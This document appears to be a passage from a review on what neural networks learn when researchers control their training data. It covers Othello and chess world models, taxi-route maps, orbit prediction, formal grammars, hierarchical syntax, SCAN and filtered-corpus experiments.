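Games suit controlled rearing because their rules are exact. A program can generate millions of legal games and list every legal next move at any point, so researchers can check a model's predictions against that list. They can also leave a whole branch of play out of the training data, such as every game with a certain opening.

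### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose four squares in a row contain a black disc, then two white discs, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square, which turns both white discs black. If the first disc were white, Black could play there only by trapping a disc in another line.

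The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, from random weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with a separate symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc (the four centre squares are filled at the start). The input did not show which squares were adjacent, such as B4 and C4. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. For a second network, trained on about 112,000 games by expert players, the rate was 5.17%.

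To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%. If the test games were divided equally among the four openings, the rate for the withheld opening was at most 0.08%, even if every error occurred there.

The network cannot have achieved this result by recalling complete sequences, but the withheld games were not entirely new to it. C5 still occurred as a later move in the training games. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position, so the network may have already seen some of the test positions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

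### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% when it used the activity of an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

A probe can detect information that the network does not use. The researchers therefore changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, without changing the input. In the example above, changing the black disc to white in the network's representation should remove the empty square from the predicted moves, unless another line makes it legal.

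If eight moves are legal on the altered board, the researchers take the network's eight most probable moves and count both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong choice therefore adds two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it, or about one wrong choice in every 17 positions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

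The impossible boards provide the stronger evidence. No game in the corpus could have contained them, so the network must have computed the legal moves from its representation of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues could read the board well only with nonlinear probes. Linear probes, which use weighted sums of the network's activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours", meaning discs of the player about to move and discs of the opponent, reached 99.6% accuracy.

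The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Black discs are "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. The activity that indicates a black disc on one turn therefore indicates a white disc on the next, so a single weighted sum cannot distinguish black discs from white ones on both players' turns.

This discovery made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activity at each layer:

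x′ = x + αp,

where x is the original activity, p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" or "yours", and α sets the size of the change. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the test to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

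*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may often be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, however, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network probably used more than one method.

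Smaller networks show more clearly that a network can encode the board without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could also read the board from a one-layer network, but interventions indicated that the network did not use this information to choose its next move. A four-layer network did use it.

### Chess from human games

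Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the dataset was too small. He trained transformers from scratch on the written records of 16 million human chess games, which the models processed one character at a time.

His larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games he sampled had departed from the training set by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating memorized games. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes of a network with random weights.

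Karvonen also edited the network's represented board, deleting a piece that the network was about to move but leaving the written record unchanged. If the network used the altered board, its moves should be legal without that piece. The edit raised the proportion of such moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. It also made some other pieces less distinct, which may explain part of the remaining error.

A probe also classified the players in human games as strong or weak with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Adding the corresponding vector to the network's activity raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. After these openings, the network may have been predicting the moves of weak players, even though it could play better.

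A high average rate of legal moves can hide failures. If a network makes 40 moves in a game and each has an independent 99.8% chance of being legal, about 8% of its games will contain an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an adversary chooses legal chess sequences to make a network break the rules. None of the datasets or training methods tested reliably prevented such failures.

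### Chess positions outside training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to predict the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network received the current board, so it did not have to reconstruct it from the moves. From about 528 million positions, the researchers removed 2.5 million that could arise only through pawn promotion, in which a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The training data therefore contained no boards with three white queens, for example.

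| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of position | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than in training | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Back-row pieces shuffled at the start (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than the choice of good moves did. Measuring move quality by agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the decline in some cases, because a starting position may offer several equally good moves. But the network showed a similar weakness in full games. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in a tournament with five versions of a conventional chess program.

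These tests resemble those in the previous section that combined practised facts in new ways. The pieces and squares were all familiar, but the network had to apply what it had learned about them to a new arrangement. On one set of unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to attack. Whether such a move is legal depends on several pieces at once.

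### Why the next move is a weak test

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the underlying system. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

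Their measures test moves further ahead. For example, on a smaller board with two columns, L and R, and three spaces in each, the sequences LR and RL lead to the same position, so a network should accept the same continuations after both. The compression measure tests whether it does.

The sequences LL and LR lead to different positions, but either column is a legal next move in both. The difference appears only two moves ahead, because column L has room for two more discs after LR but only one after LL. The distinction measure tests whether the network accepts continuations such as two more discs in L after the sequence that allows them and rejects them after the other.

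Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to taxi routes in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next turn, given a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. They also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. In the table, distinction means the proportion of true differences that the network recognized.

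| Training data | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello: expert games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random legal games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, it completed only 6% of its journeys. The network trained on random walks still performed well with one turn in ten replaced, but its completion rate fell to 51% when they replaced three turns in four.

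The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. This map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate, so occasional mistakes did not seem to explain the impossible streets.

The compression measure is good at detecting imperfections, but the score of 0.50 does not show how large they are. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as failure. A network that independently accepted each continuation 97.7% of the time would also score about 0.50.

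Networks trained on random data did better in both settings. Purposeful play and efficient routes leave many legal moves unexplored, much as having only one biography per person in Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus tied facts to a single context. The random datasets were also larger, but size cannot fully explain the difference, because a network trained on 31 million varied shortest routes did no better on compression than one trained on the basic set, which was about a tenth the size.

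### A second look at the taxi network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the conclusion about the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe also predicted the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections withheld from the probe's training.

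The network used this map. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the taxi's position with that of another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers inserted representations of random intersections.

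They attribute the incoherent routes to the network losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. After many moves, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the correct intersection weakened and another could take over. Such situations made up 0.1% of training states but 5.4% of states in the test that produced the strange map.

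This also changes how to interpret the compression measure. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network failed the compression test on 94 pairs, but its internal activity indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The failures arose later, during the long continuations.

Losing track of position explains only part of the failure. When the researchers supplied the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the journeys with frequent detours still failed.

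Much of the original criticism still holds despite the reply. The networks trained on the two kinds of shortest routes predicted legal turns without an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in these networks.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. This objective made the map drawn from their routes more consistent with the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks, and a probe found the correct next intersection for 94.8% of moves in the network trained with this objective, compared with 81.9% in the other.

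### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict a system accurately without learning the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. The transformer predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler likewise described orbits accurately before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

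To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The correct rule is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different wrong law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered the correct law.

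The comparison may have been unfair to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the trajectories may have lacked information that the comparison model received. Asking the network for acceleration, which does not depend on the planet's mass, would be a fairer test. But missing masses would not explain why none of the five formulas contained the correct relation to distance.

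The way positions were encoded may have made the law harder to learn. The network received each coordinate as one of about 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols represented neighbouring points. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisits the orbit experiment and emphasizes the role of inductive biases.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a broader test of what a network learns from a few new examples. Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. "Right" and "right, stay" both take it to position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on some labelled sequences. A network that generalizes by position should give both sequences the same label. Across many random labellings, it should also treat two sequences differently if they end at different positions. The researchers score these two tendencies separately,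 with 1 as a perfect score.

For Othello, the test used boards in place of positions on the line. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating sequences alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for distinguishing sequences that led to different boards. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board in a new task.

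The trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it sometimes got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. But these networks may have been weaker than Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. The researchers report that the networks' most probable moves were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT.

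A network that groups positions by their legal moves may still have a map. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, but a probe could still distinguish them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity made errors less harmful, because a turn that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the real one too.

### From a readable board to a rule

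The board can be read from the network's activity. Interventions show that the network uses this board to choose moves, and tests with impossible positions show that it does so even for boards that don't occur in real games. But the network could still have learned how each line of squares works separately, rather than learning the rules of Othello in a general form.

Othello has only 960 ways to trap discs, counting every combination of a square to play on, a direction and a number of trapped discs across the 60 playable squares. A network that tracked the board and stored these 960 patterns could play legally in any position without a general rule that applied to every line. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis of an Othello network that found "bags of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, instead of a coherent model.

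Withholding an opening cannot show whether the network learned a general rule or such a list, because the remaining games still contain the same lines. A sharper experiment would withhold particular patterns, such as every move that traps three discs along one diagonal, while keeping such moves along other lines. If the network then recognized the withheld moves as legal, it would have applied the rule to a line on which it had never seen that pattern.

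*MetaOthello* (2026) describes another way to separate the game from its symbols. One version keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the symbols for the squares, so researchers can test whether a network trained on both the original and scrambled games represents equivalent positions in the same way. The withheld diagonal would instead test whether a network extends the rule for trapping discs to a new case.

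## Artificial languages and grammars

Othello's fixed board limits how far a test position can differ from those in training, but formal languages have no such limit. A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, and the set can be infinite even if the strings use only two symbols.

Balanced brackets are a simple example. The string "([])" belongs to the language because each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. "([)]" contains the same brackets but does not belong. To check a string, a program can put each opening bracket on top of a pile, called a stack, and remove the top one when the matching closing bracket appears.

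A second example is the copy language, which contains every string made of a word written twice, such as "abbabb". A stack is the wrong kind of memory for this because it returns symbols in reverse order, so "abb" comes back as "bba". The program needs a memory it can read from the beginning.

Both languages allow strict tests because a program can check whether any string belongs to them. Researchers can therefore test models on strings that are longer than those in training, or that combine familiar parts in a new way, and still know the correct answer.

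### A grammar that is hard to parse

Allen-Zhu and Li, who created the invented biographies, began their series *Physics of Language Models* with strings from context-free grammars. Each rule in such a grammar replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. All the balanced strings above come from rules that replace S with (S), [S], SS or nothing.

The hardest of the main grammars has seven levels. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, and each symbol has three or four rules. After six rounds of replacement, only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. Half the strings are longer than 247 digits, and the longest possible string has 729.

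The same short run of digits can come from several different symbols, or from the end of one and the start of another. Checking a string therefore requires comparing many ways of dividing it up. The standard method, dynamic programming, works from short stretches to long ones. For a rule that replaces a with b and c, it uses the condition

D(i, k, b) and D(k, j, c) ⇒ D(i, j, a),

where D(i, j, a) means that symbol a could have produced the digits between positions i and j. A grammar derived from real English text was much easier. Its sentences averaged 28 tokens, and transformers with about 100,000 weights learned it well.

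Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer transformers with about 86 million weights on 4.9 billion symbols newly generated from a grammar. The networks then had to generate whole strings or complete new ones from their first 50 symbols. Those that encoded the distance between symbols usually followed the grammar perfectly. The original GPT-2 design, which numbers positions from the start, did worse than a network whose attention did not depend on the input.

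The networks cannot have succeeded by memorizing strings, since the grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ of them. Their output was also about as varied as the grammar's. One network's strings had an entropy of about 270 bits, compared with 268 for the true grammar.

Probes predicted which symbol each digit came from at every level of the grammar, although the training strings did not show these symbols. In a network that used relative positions, accuracy ranged from 93% to 100% across five levels, compared with 45% to 71% in an untrained network. After correcting for distance, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that attention tended to connect the ends of neighbouring phrases. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, which has to combine information from the same places.

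This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the probe results. The network with fixed attention scored about as well on the probes, so a readable parse does not require the attention pattern that resembles dynamic programming. Intervening on the parse, as was done with the represented Othello board, would give stronger evidence that the network uses it. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each network only once, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the random seed.

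The networks were less reliable when the input contained mistakes. When the researchers randomly replaced digits in the opening of each string, at a rate of 15%, networks trained only on correct strings completed about 30% of the strings according to the original grammar. Training on strings with errors raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error, if the network favoured its most probable continuations. Errors in one training string in ten were enough.

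### Strings longer than those in training

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked formal languages by the complexity of their grammars. Each level of this Chomsky hierarchy corresponds to the kind of memory a program needs to recognize its languages. Regular languages require only a fixed number of internal states, context-free languages require a stack, and context-sensitive languages require something like a tape, which the program can read and write at any point.

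In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested whether this ranking predicts what neural networks can learn. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Some models were transformers. The others were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, and some of these had an added stack or tape. The table gives the average accuracy per symbol on the longer strings for the best run of each type. Guessing would give 50%, or 20% for sorting.

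| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even count) | Fixed states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Write a string twice | Tape | 50% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50% | 53% | 100% | 54% |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 28% | 78% | 71% | 92% |

The recurrent networks mostly matched the hierarchy. Inspection showed that a network with a stack had learned to reverse a string in the expected way, by storing every symbol on the stack and then taking them off one at a time. Transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They reached 90% on only two of the 15 tasks and failed at parity, which a two-state machine can solve by starting at "even" and switching state whenever it reads a 1.

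The two tasks on which transformers succeeded depend little on position. Sorting ignores the original order, and the other task only requires comparing the first and last symbols. Delétang and colleagues therefore suspect that the failures on other tasks come from the position encoding, the signal that tells a transformer each symbol's position. Longer strings produce values of this signal that did not occur in training. On the reversal task, activity in the network's early layers was similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

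Since the scores come from the best of ten random seeds, an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation for the failures. The results apply only to these architectures and training methods. Delétang and colleagues note that suitable weights may exist even if training did not find them. The transformers also had to produce the answer in a single pass, without using their earlier output as input.

Relative position encodings alone have not solved the problem. They helped Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learn difficult grammars at familiar lengths, but Delétang and colleagues had already tested several of them, and the table shows the best result. Changes to the computation itself have helped more. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve networks of linked equations. One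 value might be 20 and another 2, with a third defined as their sum. All arithmetic was modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

The training problems had up to 32 values, and the test problems had up to 128. Transformers that learned to write out their steps could solve problems slightly larger than those in training, but their performance fell rapidly as the problems grew further. Altabaa and colleagues tested a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems. It also stores intermediate results as discrete codes and includes a way to correct errors. They report that this design generalized perfectly to problems several times larger than those in training.

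This design reuses weights, like the looped networks that could combine unpractised facts. But the researchers also supervised its intermediate results during training, which partly taught it the procedure. The result shows that a modified transformer can apply a procedure to larger problems, but not that it would discover one from questions and answers alone.

### Training data that fit two rules

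If a network is trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, its training data contain no direct evidence about how to process longer ones. The data fit the rule "reverse the string", but they also fit any rule that gives the same outputs for strings of up to 40 symbols and different outputs for longer ones. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, studied this bias by building an ambiguity into a small artificial version of English with 75 words. Networks had to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb such as "do" or "don't" to the front. Two rules fit every question in training, but they give different results for a sentence like this one:

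| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Move the main verb's auxiliary | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

The first rule is hierarchical because it requires finding the main clause, while the second is linear because it depends only on word order. Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing the sentences that would distinguish it from the linear one. Researchers disagree about whether children lack such evidence.

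The training set left out questions based on statements of this type. It did include the statements themselves, which the networks had to repeat unchanged, so the sentence structure was familiar. In the test, McCoy and colleagues checked the first word of each question, because networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence.

Most of the recurrent networks tended to follow the linear rule, but small differences in design could reverse the result. One common type chose the main auxiliary 1% of the time without attention and 78% of the time with a simple form of attention. This rate also varied widely among networks that differed only in their random seed, from 17% to 90% in one design.

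A second task tested whether the networks that moved the main auxiliary had a general bias towards hierarchy. They had to change "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", giving "swims", but a rule based on the nearest noun gives "swim". All the ordinary recurrent networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun at least 95% of the time, including those that had moved the correct auxiliary, so their success with questions was not evidence of a general bias.

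Only the network that processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree consistently generalized hierarchically, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. Marking the correct structure with brackets in the text did not give an ordinary recurrent network the same preference. The tree-based network could also learn the linear rules when the training data clearly supported them, so its structure did not force it to generalize hierarchically.

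McCoy and colleagues concluded that models may need built-in syntactic structure to generalize as people do, at least when they learn from text alone. They did not test transformers. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) examines the same question in networks with a stack and adds German questions and passive sentences to the tasks.

### Longer training and a different objective

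Later experiments with transformers weaken the case for built-in tree structure. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) tested whether grokking, the delayed generalization seen with combined facts, also occurs when the training data fit more than one rule. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which reviews this work, transformers that predict the next word can switch from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, but only after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence has levelled off.

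The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five objectives on five datasets and found that only language modelling, which means predicting each next word, consistently led to strong hierarchical generalization. One possible reason is simplicity. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects, while a linear grammar has to describe it separately in each place. The study weighs simplicity against fit with Bayes' rule:

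P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G),

where D is the training data and G a grammar. P(D | G) measures how well the grammar predicts the data, and P(G) is higher for simpler grammars.

Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the higher P(G | D), but not in a case where the linear grammar had the higher value. This correlation supports the explanation but does not show that the networks compare grammars.

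Random seeds still make a large difference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training 80 transformers on the question task for each of several mixes of two kinds of statement. Statements with a clause in the middle of the main sentence, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", encourage the hierarchical rule, while those with the extra clause at the end encourage the linear rule. The outcomes formed two clusters. If half the networks trained on a given mix followed each rule perfectly, their average score would be 50%, even though each network would score either 0% or 100%.

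*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) creates the same ambiguity in real text by removing the sentences that distinguish the rules.

### Familiar words in new combinations

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks from scratch on different parts of the set. The table gives results for the network design that did best overall.

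| What the test contained | Correct sequences |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.7% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 13.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", seen only alone in training | 90% |
| New combinations with "jump", seen only alone in training | 0.08% |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the networks relied on having practiced an action within a sequence. They had practiced turning left this way during training, because it was part of other commands such as "walk left", but they had produced the jumping action only in response to the single word "jump". A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" would have no trouble with "jump twice".

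Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks, changing the meanings of words from one to the next. Each task's input included a few solved examples, from which the network had to infer the meanings and combine them. Its error rate on new combinations with "jump" was below 1%, but it failed every time on the longer sequences.

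This success shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to recombine words without built-in rules for doing so, although it depended on practice designed for the purpose. Like the questions mixed into the invented biographies, this practice taught the network to use information in a way that the original training data did little to encourage.

More varied data can help without special practice. The COGS benchmark tests whether networks can translate sentences into logical formulas. In one of its tests, phrases such as "the cake on the table" are objects in training but subjects in the test. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes making the noun phrases in the training sentences more varied by adding adjectives, relative clauses and plurals. As a control, the researchers added seven verb tenses, which vary the data but not the noun phrases. As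 they had predicted, the tenses did not significantly improve performance. The variety has to be in the part of the sentence that the network must recombine.

### Combining repeating patterns

*Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, early 2026) tested both new combinations and extrapolation within one task. Transformers had to add two repeating sequences of digits, keeping only the last digit of each sum. If the first sequence repeats 1, 2, 3 and the second repeats 1, 2, the answer repeats 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5.

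The period is the length of the repeating part. In training, both periods ranged from 4 to 14, but the researchers left out all 16 combinations in which both were between 8 and 11. The networks still saw each period from 8 to 11 in other combinations. A second test used periods outside the training range.

| Training set-up | Familiar combinations | Withheld combinations | Periods outside the range |
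|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer transformer | 94.7% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Narrower range, two combinations withheld | – | 56.5% | 22.7% |
| Seven-layer transformer | – | 57.2% | 32.7% |

The rule never changes, so a network that had learned it should have been as accurate on the withheld combinations as on the familiar ones. But the three-layer transformer scored only moderately above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random. Accuracy showed a similar drop with a second way of combining the sequences, circular convolution, falling from 80.6% to 15.9% on withheld combinations.

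Liu and colleagues argue that a common position encoding can represent repetition in a sequence but not the repeated application of a rule. They acknowledge that this analysis leaves out other parts of the transformer, including attention, so it does not prove that transformers cannot learn the task. Their networks also could not write out intermediate steps, which here would mean listing the two digits before adding them. The training was not entirely from scratch, because Liu and colleagues used fixed representations of the digits from an existing language model, Qwen2.5, to try to stop the networks from learning shortcuts based on the size of the numbers.

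RWKV, an architecture that carries a running state from one symbol to the next, performed very differently from the transformer. It scored 64.4% on familiar combinations, 62.6% on withheld ones and 60.4% outside the range. Liu and colleagues caution against calling this a success, because the network had not learned the training task well. But its accuracy hardly depended on whether it had seen a combination, so what it had learned was less tied to particular periods than what the transformer had learned.

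Withholding fewer combinations from a narrower range nearly doubled the transformer's accuracy on the withheld combinations but did not change its accuracy outside that range. Similarly, meta-learning on SCAN solved the problem of new combinations but not the problem of longer sequences. More varied examples can make a rule that covers all familiar combinations easier to learn than a list of separate cases. But these examples contain no information about lengths that never occur, so a network's behaviour at those lengths depends much more on its architecture and how it was trained.

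## Ordinary text with chosen parts left out

The artificial languages in the last section lacked much of what might help someone learn a real language, such as large numbers of partly similar phrases. Researchers can keep this material by starting with ordinary text and removing, altering or limiting some of its content. The results are less certain, however, because the filter may miss some instances of the target, and this leakage could explain a model's later success.

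Even a filter that removes every example of a construction leaves other relevant text in the corpus. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) sets out a distinction from language acquisition research between direct evidence, which is examples of the construction, and indirect evidence, which is other material from which a learner could infer that the construction is acceptable. Filtering experiments remove the direct evidence to test how much a learner can infer from the indirect evidence.

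### A rare phrase without examples

Misra and Mahowald did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. A search program found 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They used the test described earlier, which compares each proper phrase with four corrupted versions.

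Networks trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and those trained without the 2,448 phrases got 47%. Guessing would give 6.25%. If the four comparisons in each item were independent, these results would mean about 91% and 83% correct on each comparison. The filtered networks also gave lower scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", which people reject.

Leakage could have contributed, because the search program found only 17 of 18 hand-checked examples. At that rate it would have missed about 140 phrases in the whole corpus. To allow for 300 missed phrases, Misra and Mahowald changed 300 of the phrases in the full corpus to a scrambled order, and networks trained on it were hardly any better at that order. The control is not exact, because the scrambled phrases competed with more than 2,000 normal ones, while phrases left in the filtered corpus would have had no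 such competition.

Another comparison is valid even if the search missed some phrases. When the researchers rewrote all the phrases they had found in the order "five beautiful a days", networks trained on the altered corpus scored 37% on that order and about 43% on the normal one. The networks learned less about the odd order from more than 2,000 examples than they learned about the normal order from the rest of the corpus.

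### The phrases that help

To find the source of this indirect evidence, Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of phrase along with the target. They measured the effect with a score that corrects for how common the individual words are:

SLOR(C) = (1/|C|) log [p_m(C | prefix) / p_u(C)],

where C is the phrase, |C| is its length, p_m is the probability that the network gives it after the preceding words, and p_u is its probability based on word frequencies alone.

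Removing phrases that treat a plural measure as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made the unseen target phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look more similar to the target. Removing a large amount of random text reduced the likelihood less than removing the measure phrases did, so the loss of data does not explain the drop. These figures measure likelihood and do not show how far accuracy would have fallen.

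Scores also fell when "a" came before adjectives and numerals equally often, instead of about 15 times as often before adjectives as before numerals. The scores of a simple baseline that uses only the previous three words fell too, so some of the networks' success may come from local word statistics. The baseline showed no comparable effect for the measure phrases.

When the networks did see examples, variety helped, as it had with the invented biographies. Misra and Mahowald divided the phrases into two halves of 1,224, one with more varied words than the other. The more varied half generally led to higher scores for new phrases, although varying the numerals alone made little difference.

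### Fifteen filters on Wikipedia

Results for one rare phrase may not apply to other constructions. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) made 15 filtered versions of an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus. Their filters targeted subject-verb agreement, agreement between nouns and words like "these", passives, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", quantifiers, and words such as "ever" that only fit certain contexts.

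The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of about the same size, with five random seeds for each corpus. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its memory. The test used pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, and a network was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On the constructions missing from their training, transformers averaged 68.8% accuracy, 4.6 percentage points lower than transformers trained on the full corpus. LSTMs averaged 66.7%, a drop of 5.4 points. Both kinds of network kept roughly three quarters or more of their advantage over guessing, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But some individual drops were large, as these examples show.

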